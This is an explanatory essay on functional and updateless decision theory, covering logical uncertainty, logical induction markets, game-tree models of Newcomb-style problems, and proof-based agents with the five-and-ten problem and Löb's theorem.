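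But many programs take both boxes, and Fiona has to suppose that she is running one of them. In Newcomb's problem it doesn't matter which, because the predictor considers only which boxes she takes. At the gym it matters a lot, because she gains $1,000 and loses nothing if the program differs from hers only in skipping today's session, but loses the million if it skips every session.

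## Probabilities for mathematical facts

Whichever supposition Fiona uses, she also needs numbers. To value two-boxing, she has to know how likely box B is to be full if her function returns "both". An evidential theorist would look for a conditional probability:

P(full | "both") = P(full and "both") / P("both")

But Fiona's function returns "only B". That is a mathematical fact, and standard probability theory gives every mathematical fact a probability of 1 and every mathematical falsehood a probability of 0. So the calculation becomes:

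P(full | "both") = 0 / 0

Under the standard rules of probability, working out a mathematical fact has no value. The rule responsible is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how demanding this is with the 87,653rd digit of pi. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it's a 7, because in logic any statement implies a true one. Someone who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated it.

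With ordinary uncertainty, such as when a computer's output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin, and probability theory tells us how to change our minds when we do. But if the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit is even, we could find the answer just by thinking for long enough. Probability theory doesn't allow for that kind of uncertainty, which is the kind Fiona has about her own function.

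Perhaps Fiona could ignore any output with a probability of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares use this rule when they formalise EDT, and they point out that it makes the choice of Eve, their evidential agent, depend on her starting beliefs. If Eve begins certain that she'll take both boxes, she considers no other option and takes both. The rule would be even worse for FDT, because standard probability theory makes every agent certain of her function's output from the start. Fiona would consider only that output and would choose it. An agent whose function returned a terrible choice would do the same, and she would also be following FDT.

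### Staying certain of arithmetic

The published formula avoids the division by using the do operator. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says he thinks an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood no longer has a probability function. While Fiona imagines that her function returned "both", she presumably stays certain of elementary facts such as the axioms of arithmetic, since she couldn't work out anything if she were unsure whether 0 = 1. But these facts entail that her function returned "only B". So she gives probability 1 to some statements and probability 0 to something that follows from them, which the rule forbids.

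The incoherence appears only when we read the label on the node for Fiona's function as a statement of mathematics and include the axioms of arithmetic among her beliefs. The do operator doesn't cause it by itself. After Fiona sets the node to "both", the probabilities that box B is full and that it's empty still add up to 1. Her graph for Newcomb's problem has no node for the axioms, so nothing in it contradicts the new setting.

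Yudkowsky and Soares want her beliefs to include mathematics. If she is certain of the axioms but her variable for 6288 + 1048 gives 7336 a probability below 1, she breaks the rule before she supposes anything. So does anyone who accepts the axioms but is unsure of a hard sum. The strength of the objection to FDT therefore depends partly on whether there is a defensible way to be uncertain about mathematics.

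### What Joyce's theorem requires

Schwarz also cared about coherence because of the claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT. Representation theorems derive the rule of maximising expected utility from conditions on an agent's preferences, and they are among the main general arguments for the rule.

In Joyce's version of the theorem, from *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the agent ranks how desirable and how likely various things are under various suppositions. If these rankings obey Joyce's axioms, there are probabilities and utilities that represent them. The theorem doesn't require a particular kind of supposition, so evidential and causal theorists can both use it. Joyce says that they differ only about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT just adds a third perspective, in which the agent's suppositions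 respect logical constraints as well as causal ones.

Schwarz replies that Joyce doesn't allow just any kind of supposition. He finds two conditions at the very start of the theorem that he thinks FDT breaks:

1. Supposing A must leave the agent with a coherent probability function.
2. A must be true on the supposition that is used to evaluate A.

FDT breaks the first if Fiona stays certain of arithmetic, and the second in blackmail cases like Donald's.

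We may be able to get round the second condition by letting A be "FDT returns 'refuse'" instead of the act of refusing. Setting the node makes A certain, and the theorem would then be about Donald's preferences among outputs, which suits the formula better. The first condition is also met if we treat the node as a bare label and leave arithmetic out. But then Fiona can't believe anything that would let her calculate the node's value, and she is supposed to be clever enough to work out that she one-boxes.

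I don't think this dispute matters much to whether FDT is well defined. Schwarz himself says that a representation theorem would be optional if Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't claimed to have one. Joyce leaves the choice of perspective open, so even if his theorem covered FDT, Fiona couldn't use it to work out how likely a full box is if her function returns "both".

### A market in mathematical sentences

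Abram Demski answered the coherence objection in his comments on MacAskill's note. He thinks logical induction goes a long way towards meeting it, because it produces something that has many of the virtues of a probability function but doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from known facts.

Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, including Soares and Jessica Taylor, developed logical induction from a traditional argument for the rules of probability. It says that if your degrees of belief break the rules, a bookie can sell you a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money however things turn out. In that argument, the bookie may use any logical fact, including ones you had no hope of working out. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that you be safe from bookies who can calculate their bets reasonably quickly.

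They imagine a market that works like this:

- Every sentence in some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has shares that pay $1 if the sentence is true. The price of a share on a given day is the sentence's probability that day, so 75 cents means 75%.
- A theorem prover publishes more proofs as the days go by.
- Traders see the prices and decide what to buy and sell. On day n, a trader may spend only an amount of time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Computer scientists call such a strategy efficiently computable.
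- A trader exploits the market if her possible winnings grow without limit while her possible losses don't. To value her shares on a given day, one considers every assignment of truth and falsehood that fits what the prover has published so far.

A logical inductor is any sequence of daily prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A market that left "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail, because a trader could buy one share every day. She would risk only what she spent before the proof came out, and would then make 50 cents a day.

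Now take a long list of claims that various digits of pi are 7s, with each digit so far along that nobody can calculate it in time. About one claim in ten is true, and we'll assume there is no quick way to guess which. If the shares cost 5 cents, they would pay 10 cents each on average, so a trader could keep buying them and make 5 cents a share. If they cost 15 cents, she could make the same profit by selling them. She waits for old bets to be settled before making new ones, so she never has much at risk. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents. When the prover calculates a digit, the price of its share goes to $1 or $0.

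Traders can correct the prices without knowing what the sentences mean. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Traders who notice this can profit until the prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" add up to about $1, long before the program finishes running. This is useful for FDT because Fiona can be unsure which output her function returns while being sure that it returns exactly one.

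It isn't obvious that such prices exist, since prices and trades depend on each other. One difficult case is the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." It's true if its price is below 50 cents, so everyone wants to buy, and false otherwise, so everyone wants to sell. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this by requiring trades to change continuously with prices. A trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and looks for prices that it can't profit from.

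"Logical Induction" proves that the prices obey all the usual rules of probability in the limit of infinitely many days, though they may break those rules on any particular day. So there is a precise and quite demanding standard for being uncertain about mathematics, and Demski is right that Fiona can meet it without knowing everything that follows from her beliefs.

### Conditioning on a false sentence

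Fiona must not only be uncertain about her output but also suppose outputs that she doesn't return. Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of A given B by the usual ratio. They prove that conditioning all of a logical inductor's prices on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence. So it seems Fiona could add "my function returns 'both'" to the axioms and read off the price of "box B is full".

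However, the theorem doesn't help if the new sentence contradicts the axioms. Once the prover has published enough to reveal the contradiction, no consistent assignment of truth and falsehood remains by which to value a trader's shares. No trader then counts as exploiting the market, so any prices pass the test. When the price of the condition is zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set the probability of everything given that condition to 1. For readers who want a justification, they suggest the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. This brings back explosion, so Fiona is certain both that the box is full and that it's empty.

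"Logical Induction" doesn't claim to have solved the problem of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. If you had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, she would have told you something sensible about elliptic curves. The theorem was proved in 1994, so it is now correct, though unhelpful, to say that 1 = 2 would follow. A logical inductor probably has reasonable conditional probabilities in the years before such a proof, but the paper says it has no guarantee of this.

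Fermat's last theorem took more than three centuries to prove, but Fiona can work out in two lines that she'll take one box. Once she has, she no longer has conditional probabilities for the other option. To use them, she would have to consult the market before she had finished thinking about which option to take.

The criterion constrains prices only in the long run, which is a further difficulty for an agent who faces Newcomb's problem only once. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if you set all its prices to zero on the 23rd day. If Fiona has to choose on that day, the criterion doesn't determine which probabilities she should use. She could use the prices from the algorithm in their paper, but those depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which it lists the traders.

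The algorithm is also far too slow to run, and its inventors say they don't intend it for practical use. That seems a less serious problem here, since a theory can be well defined even if it takes too long to follow.

### Evidence about an output

Even if Fiona chooses while she is still unsure of her output, and the prices are good, they show only what an output would be evidence of, not what would happen if she returned it.

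Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she took the $100, we should say that she would have been poorer had she taken the $1 instead.

An agent who is uncertain about her own function can make this mistake about herself. Suppose Fiona hasn't finished thinking through everything she has read. She thinks that if her function returns "$1", there is a 20% chance that the reason is a notice about a collector who pays $1,000 for the bill. Conditional on that output, the $1 bill is worth 0.2 × $1,000 + 0.8 × $1 = $200.80, which is more than $100, so she takes it. If this calculation was her only reason for taking it, then there was no collector, and she has lost $99.

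Demski accepts this limitation. He says logical induction has so far given FDT's defenders only a "logically uncertain evidential conditional", which is closer in spirit to EDT and matches FDT in some problems but not in general.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that evidential conditionals are the right counterfactuals. The post claims that a bookie can Dutch-book any agent whose expectations about what would happen if she took an action differ from her expectations conditional on taking it. If that is right, FDT doesn't need a separate theory of logical counterfactuals wherever the conditional probabilities exist. But it would also lose much of what distinguishes it from EDT, such as its simple reason for smoking in the lesion problem. The post leaves the question open. It says that evidential agents do "silly things" in a puzzle called Troll Bridge, and it suggests keeping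 the two kinds of expectation distinct while requiring them to be equal.

### Acts the agent never takes

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes what goes wrong when an agent chooses by a logical inductor's conditional expectations. In his example, a program must output either 5 or 10 every day, and its utility is a tenth of its output, so it gets 0.5 or 1. It outputs 5 if the inductor's expected utility given "5" is higher than that given "10", and otherwise it outputs 10. Garrabrant finds that the program doesn't necessarily settle on 10, even though 10 gives it more utility.

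Suppose the market expects a utility of only 0.2 if the program outputs 10, and the program outputs 5. All bets on what happens if it outputs 10 are called off, because it didn't. So traders neither lose anything for being wrong about 10 nor gain anything for being right. The same thing can happen every day after that.

This is surprising, because anyone can prove that outputting 10 gives a utility of 1. It happens because the market's errors can shrink without the ratio between two prices getting more accurate. Traders notice that the program always outputs 5, so the price of "it outputs 10" falls towards zero. Suppose it has reached a tenth of a cent, and "it outputs 10 and gets 1" costs a fiftieth of a cent. These prices should be equal. The gap is less than a tenth of a cent and can keep narrowing as both prices fall, even if the second price divided by the first stays at 0.2.

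One comment beneath the post suggests that the approximation is at fault, because idealised agents with a halting oracle (an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program ever stops) don't need a special rule to avoid this trap. That may be so, but logical induction was supposed to help agents without one.

The obvious remedy is to make the agent experiment. If the program occasionally output 10 at random, some of the bets would go ahead, which would correct the price. But in Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether the predictor can foresee the experiments. Suppose Fiona plays every day, and 1% of the time a random number makes her do the opposite of what she calculated. The predictor foresees her calculation perfectly but not the random number.

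While Fiona's calculations favour one box, box B is always full. She gets $1,000,000 on most days and $1,001,000 on the days when she takes both by chance. She concludes from her records that two boxes are better, so she switches. From then on box B is always empty. She gets $1,000 on most days and nothing when she takes only B by chance, so she never switches back. If the predictor could foresee the random numbers as well, she would record $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, and she would go on taking one. So she learns FDT's answer from her experiments if the predictor can foresee the random numbers, and CDT's if it can't.

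In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposes a more elaborate kind of training. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) Roughly, an agent learns how to get what it wants by calculating what other agents of its type did and what various traders had predicted. This might give better estimates than waiting for accidents. But it needs a long series of similar choices to learn from, and FDT is meant to apply to choices an agent makes once.

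Garrabrant calls the other obstacle "no updatelessness for computations". In the transparent Newcomb problem, FDT has Fiona choose without using the fact that she can see a full box. Sometimes she would have to do the same with a fact she has calculated. Suppose a predictor looks up the 87,653rd digit of pi. If it's odd, the predictor asks Fiona for $100. If it's even, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only after predicting that she would have paid had it been odd. Before Fiona has worked out the digit, a plan to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once she has worked out that the digit is odd, she gives "the digit is even" a probability of zero, and paying only loses her $100.

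She could use the prices from when "the digit is even" still cost 50 cents. But those prices also leave out everything else she has worked out since, which might include how the predictor makes predictions.

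## Choosing a policy in a game tree

Fiona's difficulty with the digit of pi mostly goes away if the predictor tosses a fair coin instead. The result of a toss doesn't follow from anything she already knows, so she can compare plans from before the toss without setting aside any mathematics. A plan to pay is still worth $4,950. Vladimir Nesov introduced this version, known as counterfactual mugging, in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Five months later, Wei Dai used it as the first example in the post that started UDT.

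In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski's main reply to MacAskill is that UDT already has the precision MacAskill finds missing in FDT. As Demski understands it, MIRI meant "FDT" as an umbrella term for a family of theories, so the vagueness was partly deliberate. UDT is a more concrete member of that family. He says it "makes perfect sense" when there is only one player and the problem is a game tree, and he thinks this is enough for much of MacAskill's discussion.

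This is stronger as an explanation of the name than as a defense of the 2017 paper, which gives a formula for FDT and compares its results with those of CDT and EDT. But if an exact version exists for a large class of problems, FDT's defenders have offered more than a promise to work the theory out later.

### From programs to policies

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The agent knows its own source code, S. It receives an input, X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output, Y. It treats the world as a program, so its utility function ranks the ways that program could run. If it isn't sure which world it is in, the ranking covers a list of programs.

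McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this out as a formula:

EU(Y, on input X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is one complete history of how all the programs run, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if the agent returns Y on receiving X. The agent returns the Y that gives the highest sum of M(X, Y, E)U(E) over all histories. The theory is called updateless because the agent doesn't discard the histories in which it would have received some other input.

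M is Dai's "mathematical intuition", and neither he nor McAllister explains how it works. In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent has to examine the predictor's code and judge how much more likely the predictor is to forecast "pay" if S returns "pay". Dai doesn't write out the predictor's code and assumes that M supplies this judgment. M has the same role as the dependence graph in FDT's formula, so this general form of UDT has the same gap.

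In February 2010 Dai fixed a different problem. Suppose that Fiona and an exact copy of her wake up in rooms numbered 1 and 2. Each can press button A or button B, and they win $10 each if they press different buttons. If Fiona asks only which button is best in room 1, A is best if her copy presses B, and B is best if her copy presses A. Her copy is in the same position, so both might press A. In the revised theory, UDT1.1, Fiona chooses a whole policy, such as "A in room 1, B in room 2", and then looks up what it says about her own room:

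EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is the policy. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also works this way, but they didn't publish it. M remains unspecified.

### The tree and the rule

cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, pointed out that some problems don't need M at all, because game theorists already have an exact way to describe them. (The author is a LessWrong contributor who uses that pseudonym.) The description is a tree with these parts:

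- Play starts at the root and follows branches until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf has a utility.
- At a chance node, each branch has a fixed probability.
- At a decision node, the player picks the branch.
- An information set is a group of decision nodes that the player can't tell apart. Her policy has to be the same at all of them.

A policy, π, says what the player does at each information set. Its value is:

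EU(π) = Σ P(z, under π) × U(z)

The sum is over the leaves, z. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the branches that lead to it, where the player's own branches count as 1 if her policy picks them and 0 otherwise. She should adopt the policy with the highest sum.

The simplest example has no predictor. In the absent-minded driver problem, from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver passes two exits that look the same, and at the second he won't remember whether he has passed the first, so the exits form one information set. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he always drives on he gets 1, and if he always leaves he gets 0. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which reaches its maximum of about 1.33 when p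 is two-thirds.

The driver compares several policies that a driver could have, using the tree to calculate the result of each by multiplication. This involves no logical counterfactual, because he doesn't suppose that a fixed function returned something other than its actual output. Schwarz's argument from explosion doesn't apply, because the tree doesn't state which policy the driver actually follows, so supposing a policy contradicts nothing in it.

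The driver's answer also assumes that he can toss a fresh coin at each exit. Scott Garrabrant raised this in the comments on cousin_it's post, using the example of two identical copies in identical rooms who win only if they choose differently. If each has her own coin, they win half the time. If they are deterministic programs with no outside source of randomness, they always lose. Garrabrant thinks it's an empirical question which kind of agent someone is, and he didn't know which kind he was. cousin_it kept the separate coins as a stated assumption, so the rule is exact once we have also settled whether the agent has them.

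MacAskill thought absurd advice followed from Demski's suggestion that FDT is supposed to do well by expected utility "with respect to the prior", meaning the probabilities before any observation. Suppose Fiona expects to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tastes both kinds and finds that she prefers hummus. MacAskill says that by her prior she should still choose avocado. In a reply about UDT, Demski points out that this overlooks that a policy can depend on what she observes. With made-up numbers, suppose there was a 60% chance that she would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 10 and the other 6. "Always choose avocado" is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, while "choose whichever I turn out to prefer" is worth 10, so under UDT she should choose hummus.

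In cases like this, choosing the best policy by the prior gives the same result as updating on what one learns. *UDT as a Nash equilibrium* describes standard expected utility theory as roughly what UDT becomes when there is one player who never forgets anything. Choosing by the prior and updating give different results when what Fiona would do after one observation affects what happens in branches where she observes something else.

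### Bomb as a tree

MacAskill's Bomb case is of this kind. The agent sees a bomb in Left. A predictor put it there because it had simulated her and forecast that she would pay $100 to take Right. Let's say burning to death is as bad for her as losing $1 trillion.

The tree depends on what the simulated agent saw. Suppose she also saw a bomb in Left. The tree then starts with her choice, followed by a chance node where the predictor misreads that choice with probability 10⁻²⁴. The real agent chooses last, with or without a bomb in Left. The simulated choice and the real choice with a bomb belong to one information set, and the real choice without a bomb belongs to another.

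If the agent's policy is always to take Left, the simulated agent takes Left and the predictor almost certainly leaves the bomb out. The expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × $1 trillion, or a trillionth of a dollar. If her policy is to take Right when there's a bomb and Left otherwise, the simulated agent takes Right, the predictor puts the bomb in, and the agent pays $100. UDT therefore recommends Left, and would do so unless death were at least as bad as losing about $10²⁶.

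In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Dai noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, the simulated choice moves to the other information set, and the values change:

| Policy | Simulation sees a bomb | Simulation sees no bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Always Left | −$10⁻¹² | −$10⁻¹² |
| Left if there's a bomb, Right if not | about −$100 | about −$1 trillion |
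| Right if there's a bomb, Left if not | about −$100 | −$10⁻²² |
| Always Right | −$100 | −$100 |

The best policy is now to take Right if there's a bomb and Left if there isn't. The simulated agent takes Left, so a bomb appears only if the predictor makes a mistake. An agent who sees one can take Right without affecting the prediction. On this reading, UDT recommends the same choice as MacAskill, so the case is no objection to UDT.

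The predictor can't just show the simulation whatever the real agent is going to see. As another commenter observes, what the real agent sees depends on the forecast, so the predictor would need the forecast in order to make it. She has to choose something to show. According to cousin_it, the original statement of the transparent Newcomb problem deals with this by stipulating that the simulated agent sees both boxes full.

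MacAskill's failure rate of one in a trillion trillion has to be something like the chance of misreading the simulation, as in the tree above. It can't be the chance of a false forecast whatever the agent's policy, because an agent who takes Left when there's a bomb and Right when there isn't always does the opposite of the forecast.

Dai also noticed that the tree assumes the agent isn't selfish. If the simulation sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she's the simulation. She might reason that the simulation will end whatever she picks, whereas if she's real, Left will burn her, so she should take Right. The tree doesn't allow for this because it assigns utilities to whole histories, not to the person at a particular node, so the simulated agent in effect cares what happens to the real one. Dai thinks this is fine for an AI, which needn't be selfish, but people plausibly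 are. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could point out that she hadn't in fact bound herself, and he wasn't sure how to answer that.

### Where the tree starts

MacAskill uses Bomb to defend a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most. Demski compares complaining about the bomb to taking a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in your favour, losing, and deciding that the bet was irrational. He says that in game theory, CDT amounts to requiring that a policy also be the best one from each later point in the game, and that UDT drops this requirement. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay from July 2026, suggests thinking of advice like UDT's as cooperation with one's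 past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. These disagreements are about which rule is right, and both rules are definite once we have the tree.

If we start the tree when the agent sees the bomb, though, UDT recommends taking Right. Demski rules this out with the principle that every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge policies by how they do from the beginning of that process. Bomb includes a predictor and her failure rate, so the tree has to include them too.

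That is reasonable for Bomb, but it doesn't always settle how far back to go. In counterfactual mugging, suppose Fiona once thought she was equally likely to meet Nesov's predictor or a different one, who gives $5,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Nesov's. If we start the tree after she learns that she is meeting Nesov's predictor, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing. If we start it before, paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 and refusing is worth 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500, so she refuses.

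The commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that an FDT agent should do well from the "natural" starting point, but doesn't define "natural". For a program, we could use whatever prior its designer gave it as the starting point. It's less clear what a person's prior is, or at what age she had it.

### Which nodes share a choice

Another modelling decision, whether to draw a prediction as a decision node or a chance node, matters more for FDT. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor simulates Fiona, we draw the simulated choice as a decision node in the same information set as her real one, and the best policy is to take one box. If the predictor only looks at her passport, we draw the prediction as a chance node, and the best policy is to take both boxes. The rule gives an exact answer for each tree, but to choose the tree we must already know whether the predictor computes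 Fiona's function.

A commenter who debated several such trees with cousin_it pointed out that people can agree on the best policy for a given tree, but they also need a theory of why the tree should be drawn one way rather than another.

Game theory's own test for information sets helps in only some cases. The absent-minded driver comes to both exits and can't tell which one he's at. A detailed simulation of Fiona might be in the same position. But if a psychologist predicts her choice from a questionnaire, nobody faces that choice while the prediction is being made, so there's no second place where Fiona might be. We could still put the prediction in her information set because it follows her decision function, but then we are using FDT's notion of dependence to draw the tree. We could also have a chance node lead to her information set with probability w and to an unrelated chance node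 otherwise, but then we have to supply w, the share of predictions that depend on her function.

In Dai's original theory, the agent was supposed to examine the world's code and find everything that depended on its own output. The tree version is exact because it leaves that work to whoever draws the tree. Demski's reply therefore answers MacAskill in cases where the structure isn't in dispute, such as Bomb once we know what the simulation sees. It doesn't help with the Scottish predictor or the shrewd judge of character, because MacAskill's question in those cases was about the structure.

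### Logic and other players

Demski himself says that the model leaves out logical uncertainty and games with several players. The digit of pi shows the problem with logical uncertainty. We can draw a tree with a chance node that gives "odd" and "even" a probability of one half each, and paying is then the best policy. But pi has a different digit in one of the branches, so the tree still contains a logical counterfactual. cousin_it asks how we know that calculating the digit by another method would give the same wrong answer in that branch, "rather than blow up the calculator". cousin_it also says that the model can't capture a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can simulate the predictor, because that problem is entirely about logical uncertainty.

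A game with several players is easy to handle if they all want the same thing, because we can treat them as one player who acts in several places. *UDT as a Nash equilibrium* notes that when everyone uses UDT in such a game, they all get the highest expected utility available. If their aims differ, Fiona's best policy depends on the others' policies, which may depend on hers.

Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver committed to never swerving does very well against someone who notices this and swerves, but if both drivers commit, they crash. An agent using UDT chooses its policy before observing anything, which gives each driver a reason to commit first. Even some problems that seem to involve only one person have this structure, because they include another agent with its own aims, such as a blackmailer. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors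 as game theory* argues that decision theory blends into game theory whenever a predictor forecasts what someone would do in circumstances that may never arise.

Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists several unsolved problems, including a version of the drivers' problem, usually called a commitment race. As far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved any of them, and he isn't sure that UDT is even on the right track. He thinks MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of work as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance.

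Some of the problems are about whether UDT gives good advice. If most people in a population use UDT, a few use CDT, and nobody can tell them apart, the CDT agents do better in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. With the payoffs from the twin case and 98% UDT agents, the UDT agents cooperate and average $980,000, while the CDT agents defect and average $981,000. Dai asks what this implies. His list also includes the selfish values from Bomb. Finally, UDT claims that different ways of reasoning about one's own place in the world are different preferences, and Dai asks where those preferences come from if that is right.

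Critics of FDT have been pressing two other problems on the list. Dai says it's still open how to define logical conditionals or logical counterfactuals, and whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions. He left this question to M in 2009. He also points out that UDT assumes an agent who has her own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. For her, whether a predictor's output depends on her own is a well-defined mathematical question, even if it's hard. People don't have their source code, and Dai doesn't know how they should reason about such correlations. Fiona could write down every rule above and still not know whether a stranger's choice belongs in her information set.

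## Agents that search for proofs about their own choice

It is easier to tell whether a stranger's choice depends on Fiona's if Fiona is a program that has the source code for both itself and the world. Fiona can then try to prove what follows from each of its possible outputs. Researchers call programs that choose this way proof-based agents. FDT's defenders have offered two kinds of exact model, game trees and proof-based agents. With proof-based agents, nobody has to decide beforehand which parts of the world depend on the agent's choice.

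### The basic program

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version in which A() is the agent's program and U() is a program that works out what happens in the world:

```
A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each act a:
            if there is a proof of "if A() = a, then U() = u":
                return a
    return the first act on the list
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe programs and their outputs. A() refers to its own code by quining.

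In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the world's program could be:

```
U():
    if A() = "only B", put $1,000,000 in box B
    pay out whatever is in box B
    if A() = "both", pay out another $1,000
```

This runs the agent's program once for the prediction and again for the actual choice. The agent can't run U() to find its payoff, because U() runs A(), which would run U() again, and so on forever. But it can reason about the code. If A() returns "only B", it does so both times, and the payoff is $1,000,000. The agent first looks for a proof that one of the acts leads to $1,001,000. There is no such proof, so it moves on to $1,000,000, finds the short proof for "only B", and takes one box.

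The search would also work if the predictor ran a rewritten copy of the agent, as long as the two provably give the same output. So the agent needs neither a dependence graph nor a definition of "the same function". Soares and Fallenstein apply the search to blackmail. If the blackmailer has read the agent's original code and threatens only agents who will pay, there is a proof that the agent loses nothing if its program returns "refuse". The agent therefore refuses.

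There are infinitely many possible proofs, so the agent needs a halting oracle to know that none exists. Soares and Fallenstein don't mind this, since they want a definition of the best policy rather than a program to run. They worry more that the agent can use only outcomes it can prove, which is a problem in any world that involves chance.

### The five-and-ten problem

Slightly different programs of this kind can fail at a very easy choice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. U() pays out whichever bill A() picks, and the agent works like this:

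```
A():
    search for a long time for proofs of
        "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y"
    if one turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no proof and take the $10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. We would like to think that anything Peano arithmetic proves is true. Löb showed that Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for those statements P that it can already prove. Writing □P for "P is provable":

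If □P → P is provable, then P is provable.

To see why, suppose □P → P is provable, and let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then P," which quining makes possible. If S is provable, then so is P, because Peano arithmetic can check the proof of S and then apply S. We assumed that if P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, then P. This is S itself, which we have now proved. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

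Now let P be "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the search is long enough to reach it.
2. P has the form the agent is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, which makes the second half true too. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
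5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own axioms can prove this, because the argument relies only on the code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no mistakes, and P is true of this agent. But the agent rejects the $10 because of the proof, and the proof is correct only because the agent rejects the $10. More thinking won't help the agent. Garrabrant's program for logical inductors could go on choosing 5 over 10 forever, which he considers another form of the same problem.

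*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that one version of this agent isn't trying to maximise anything, because its programmer told it to look for one arbitrary statement. It also objects that the argument conflates "P is provable" with "the agent finds a proof of P". This second objection can be answered with a result from Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but Critch proves a version for systems with limited resources.

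The first complaint is partly right. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the agent take the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. If the agent instead accepted any proof about the two payoffs and took the larger one, its choice would depend on which proof it found first. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10 here, because U() is so simple. But in a more complicated world, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length.

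Making the agent less certain about what it will do often doesn't help either. Suppose it almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects that if it goes right, its circuits are damaged and other bad consequences will follow, so it goes left. If this is its only reason for going left, something is wrong with its reasoning.

### Two repairs

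The usual repair is the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any act it proves it won't take. Suppose P had a proof. The agent can see from the code of U() that taking the $10 gets it $10. It can't get both $10 and $0, so it could prove that it doesn't take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

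An agent with consistent axioms never has to use the rule, so the rule is less reckless than it looks. If the agent proved that it wouldn't take an act, it would take the act. Its axioms could then prove both that it takes the act and that it doesn't, so they would be inconsistent.

The other repair is to search in a fixed order, from the best outcome to the worst, as the basic program does. That program acts on the first proof it finds, which makes the "if" part true, so it gets the outcome in the proof if its axioms are true. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for a way to get $10 and immediately finds the proof that taking the $10 yields $10. There may also be proofs that other acts lead to absurd results, but the program never acts on them.

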